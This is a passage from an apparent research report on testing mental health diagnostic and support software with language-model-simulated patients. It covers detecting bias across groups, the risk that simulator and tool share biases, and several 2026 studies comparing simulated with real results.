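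A hypothetical tool estimates a person's PHQ-9 total and flags anyone it scores at 10 or more. On average, its estimates are accurate for group A but three points too low for group B. Among equally ill people in either group, its estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.

| True severity | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Flagged, group A | Flagged, group B |
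|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 9% | 1% |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 37% |
| 18 | 18 | 15 | Over 99% | 95% |

The error is three points at every severity, but it matters most near the threshold. At a true severity of 12, the tool misses 63% of patients in group B and 25% in group A. At 18, the gap is only about four percentage points, which a developer might dismiss. Simulated patients often turn out more ill than intended, so a developer who asks for a severity of 12 and gets 18 will not detect most of the problem.

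Comparing a diagnostic tool's raw average scores across patient groups could completely hide its bias. If real patients average 12 in group A and 15 in group B, a tool that scores group A correctly but group B three points too low will give both groups an average of 12.

Junias and colleagues use a simpler measure, which is 1 minus the difference between the shares of depressed people that a tool detects in each group. At a severity of 12 in the example, this is 1 − (0.75 − 0.37) = 0.62, where 1 would mean equal detection. The measure doesn't count false alarms, so a tool could score 1 and still wrongly flag many more healthy people in one group than in the other.

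A developer also needs many different personas in each group. A hundred runs of one persona give a good estimate only for that persona. Keough warns that treating each run as a separate person would have made the standard errors in that study four to seven times too small.

### The circularity objection

These tests rely on the simulator to portray each group accurately, which leads to an objection:

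1. To simulate a patient from a particular group, the simulator needs some idea of how people in that group express distress.
2. That idea comes from a language model and its data, which may be biased.
3. The diagnostic tool may have learned from similar data, or may even run on the same model.
4. A tool may therefore pass because it shares the simulator's bias, or fail because the simulator is wrong.

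There is good evidence that simulators can be biased. The models Keough tested exaggerated depression more for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes. In *Almost Clinical*, Llama added drug use to Afro-Caribbean patients' stories far more often than to White British patients'.

A simulator can also represent some groups better than others without adding a stereotype. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), real and simulated customers used the same AI shopping assistant. Among the real customers, the assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The simulated customers had no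 assigned dialect, so a simulator told to use one might do better. But a developer who tested the assistant only on these simulated customers would not have found that it served one group worse.

The problem can also be put as an equation. If a tool judges only a patient's words, then

P(score | severity, group) = Σ P(score | words) × P(words | severity, group)

where the sum covers everything the patient might say. The tool determines the first factor and the simulator the second. The result applies to real patients only if the simulator gets the second factor about right for every group.

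Suppose a simulator makes every depressed patient say "I" more often, and a tool uses this to detect depression. The tool would give Black and White simulated patients equal scores but could still miss depression in real Black patients, since Rai and colleagues found no link between depression and the use of "I" in Black people's Facebook posts. Conversely, if a simulator adds drug use to Afro-Caribbean patients' stories, a tool that correctly detects it will report more drug problems in that group and look biased.

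### How much the test can still show

An imperfect simulator can still expose a tool's faults, which is the best reply to the objection. The developer knows which symptoms the patient should have and can read what the patient said. If a patient plainly describes hearing voices and the tool finds no sign of psychosis, the tool has made a mistake, however badly the simulator portrays the patient's group. This kind of testing requires detailed settings, because *The Average Patient* found that patients given only a severity have almost every symptom, so a tool has almost no chance to recognise that one is absent.

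The reply is weaker when the fault is bias, because the simulator also determines whether two patients are equally ill. The same steering strength might produce a severity of 12 in one group and 9 in another. A perfectly accurate tool would then give the scores in the middle row of the invented example. To rule this out, clinicians who don't know the settings would have to rate both versions of the patient, but their judgments may also depend on the patient's group.

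What the developer changes also matters. If two patients say exactly the same words and differ only in their stated ethnicity, how the simulator portrays ethnicity hardly affects the result. Any consistent gap in scores shows that the tool reacts to the label. However, this test can't detect a tool that misinterprets how a group talks. The simulator has to change the words to test for that, so the objection applies in full.

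The team could check the changed words against real interviews by measuring how PNC participants from different groups talk at the same severity and seeing whether its simulated patients differ in the same ways. The cohort has enough African American participants to check common symptoms, but perhaps only eight of them would be in the top 5% on both of two unrelated symptom dimensions. The check is therefore weakest for rare combinations of symptoms, where simulated patients would be most useful. The PNC includes no older adults or people with limited English, so the team would need other interviews to check how it simulates them.

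Using different models for the simulator and the tool should reduce shared bias, although models trained on much the same text may still share faults. Switching simulators also shows how much a result depends on which one is used. In the shopping study, the same assistant succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Some results from simulated patients carry over to people. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere trained a program to conduct psychiatric interviews by having it practise on simulated patients. On 127 simulated cases, its score rose from 0.379 to 0.706. Psychiatrists then played patients for the trained and untrained versions. Other psychiatrists, who rated the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them, preferred the trained version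 in 46 of 60 pairs.

The simulation correctly identified the better of two programs, but that program still recommended suitable and complete treatment in only 46.7% of the interviews in which psychiatrists played patients. The psychiatrists may also share some of the simulator's stereotypes. This evidence supports using simulated patients to find faults and compare versions of a tool, but not certifying a tool as safe because it passed a simulated test.

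### An antidepressant adviser

Three studies from 2026 tested mental health software on simulated patients. One varied how patients talked while keeping their medical facts the same, much as STELLAR intends to do, but none compared ethnic groups.

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested a program that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. They built 60 medical profiles using statistics from the health records of 58,446 Americans with major depression, and ran 500 conversations. Some simulated patients used precise medical terms while others were vague and informal, and their behavior ranged from cooperative to distracted or hostile.

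The program had to match each medical fact a patient mentioned to a standard term. Its first choice was correct for 81.9% of facts from patients with high health literacy, 69.6% from those with moderate literacy and 47.6% from those with low literacy. The F1 score for its recommendations, which combines missed and mistaken ones into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), fell from 0.73 at high literacy to 0.48 at low literacy.

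This is a useful warning, but it is only partly a measure of bias. One sample patient with low literacy reports taking a "morning pill" for "my nerves", while one with high literacy reports taking 20 milligrams of fluoxetine. No listener could identify the drug from the first description, so the fair test is whether the program asks a follow-up question. Shawon and colleagues recommend that it ask patients to clarify such answers.

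The researchers also had a language model check the simulator, and it judged that the simulator had expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical facts accurately. Two human annotators largely agreed with the model on a sample. But when the researchers swapped some facts for similar but wrong ones, such as prediabetes for diabetes, the annotators often disagreed with each other about them (a kappa of 0.30, compared with 0.73 overall). A simulator could therefore make subtle errors that nobody notices.

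The researchers have not yet compared these conversations with real patients' interviews, though they plan a trial. GPT-4.1 ran both the simulated patients and the diagnostic program, so the researchers acknowledge that the two could have "correlated blind spots", even though the program never saw the patients' profiles.

### Chatbots that offer therapy

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that support people with alcohol problems. These chatbots are not diagnostic tools, but the same method could be used to test such tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro played 15 patients, covering five types of alcohol use disorder at three stages of readiness to change. After each message from the chatbot, Gemini updated ten ratings of the patient's state of mind, such as hopelessness and craving.

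The simulated patients used four ordinary chatbot versions, a deliberately harmful one and, for comparison, a US government booklet about drinking. Each of the six was tested in 30 simulated courses of up to four weekly sessions. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many patients dropped out and a few died by suicide in the simulation.

Including a harmful chatbot was a good idea, because a test that can't detect an obviously bad program is of little use. Every patient left it after one session. Its patients had fewer crises involving self-harm than those using the ordinary chatbots, probably because they left before one could occur, so counting crises alone would have made it look safer.

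Among the others, plain ChatGPT had the fewest harmful outcomes, such as relapses, with 217, and the standard government booklet had the most, with 489. The booklet may be much worse for people than any of the four chatbots, but it seems more likely that the simulator exaggerates the harm of reading alone. Settling this would require testing with real readers.

The choice of simulator may have affected the ranking of the chatbots too. With the same instructions, Gemini had 262 harmful outcomes and ChatGPT had 362. Gemini may be safer, or patients played by one Gemini model may respond better to another. Repeating the test with patients played by another company's model would help show which explanation is right.

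Six professionals and three graduate students rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5. The researchers also had the simulated patients fill in standard questionnaires, and their answers on hopelessness had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the levels they had been assigned. But the model had those levels in its prompt, so this mostly shows that it followed instructions. Steenstra and colleagues did not compare any of the results with real patients, and they say that their method can't prove a chatbot "categorically safe".

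### A program that interviews and diagnoses

Mohammadi and colleagues came closest to checking simulated results against real people. They built a system in which one program interviews a patient and another suggests diagnoses from the transcript, and compared it with a model given only plain instructions. They developed the system using 53 simulated patients and tested it on a separate 81. Its first diagnosis was correct for 60.5% of the test patients, compared with 51.9% for the plain version. GPT-5.6 Terra played the patients, conducted the interviews and made the diagnoses, so the simulated patients and the diagnostic system may share blind spots here too.

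The researchers then had the two versions interview 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided whether each supported a diagnosis. The new system agreed with them in 79.6% of its interviews and the plain version in 65.4%. The two versions interviewed different people, and the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The psychologists also saw only what the programs had asked about, so if a program never asked about mania, they could not tell whether it had missed any.

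The researchers also ran both diagnostic methods on all 101 transcripts. In the 43 cases where the psychologists saw grounds for a diagnosis, the two methods did about equally well, ranking the right diagnosis first in 29 and 26 cases. In the 58 cases where the psychologists saw no grounds for one, the new method gave no diagnosis in 39, compared with 27 for the plain method.

The simulated tests could not have revealed this difference, because every simulated patient came from a record with a diagnosis. A clinic would need to know how often a tool diagnoses people who should not get a diagnosis. The STELLAR team could test this by also simulating the young people in the PNC who were well, who made up most of the group.
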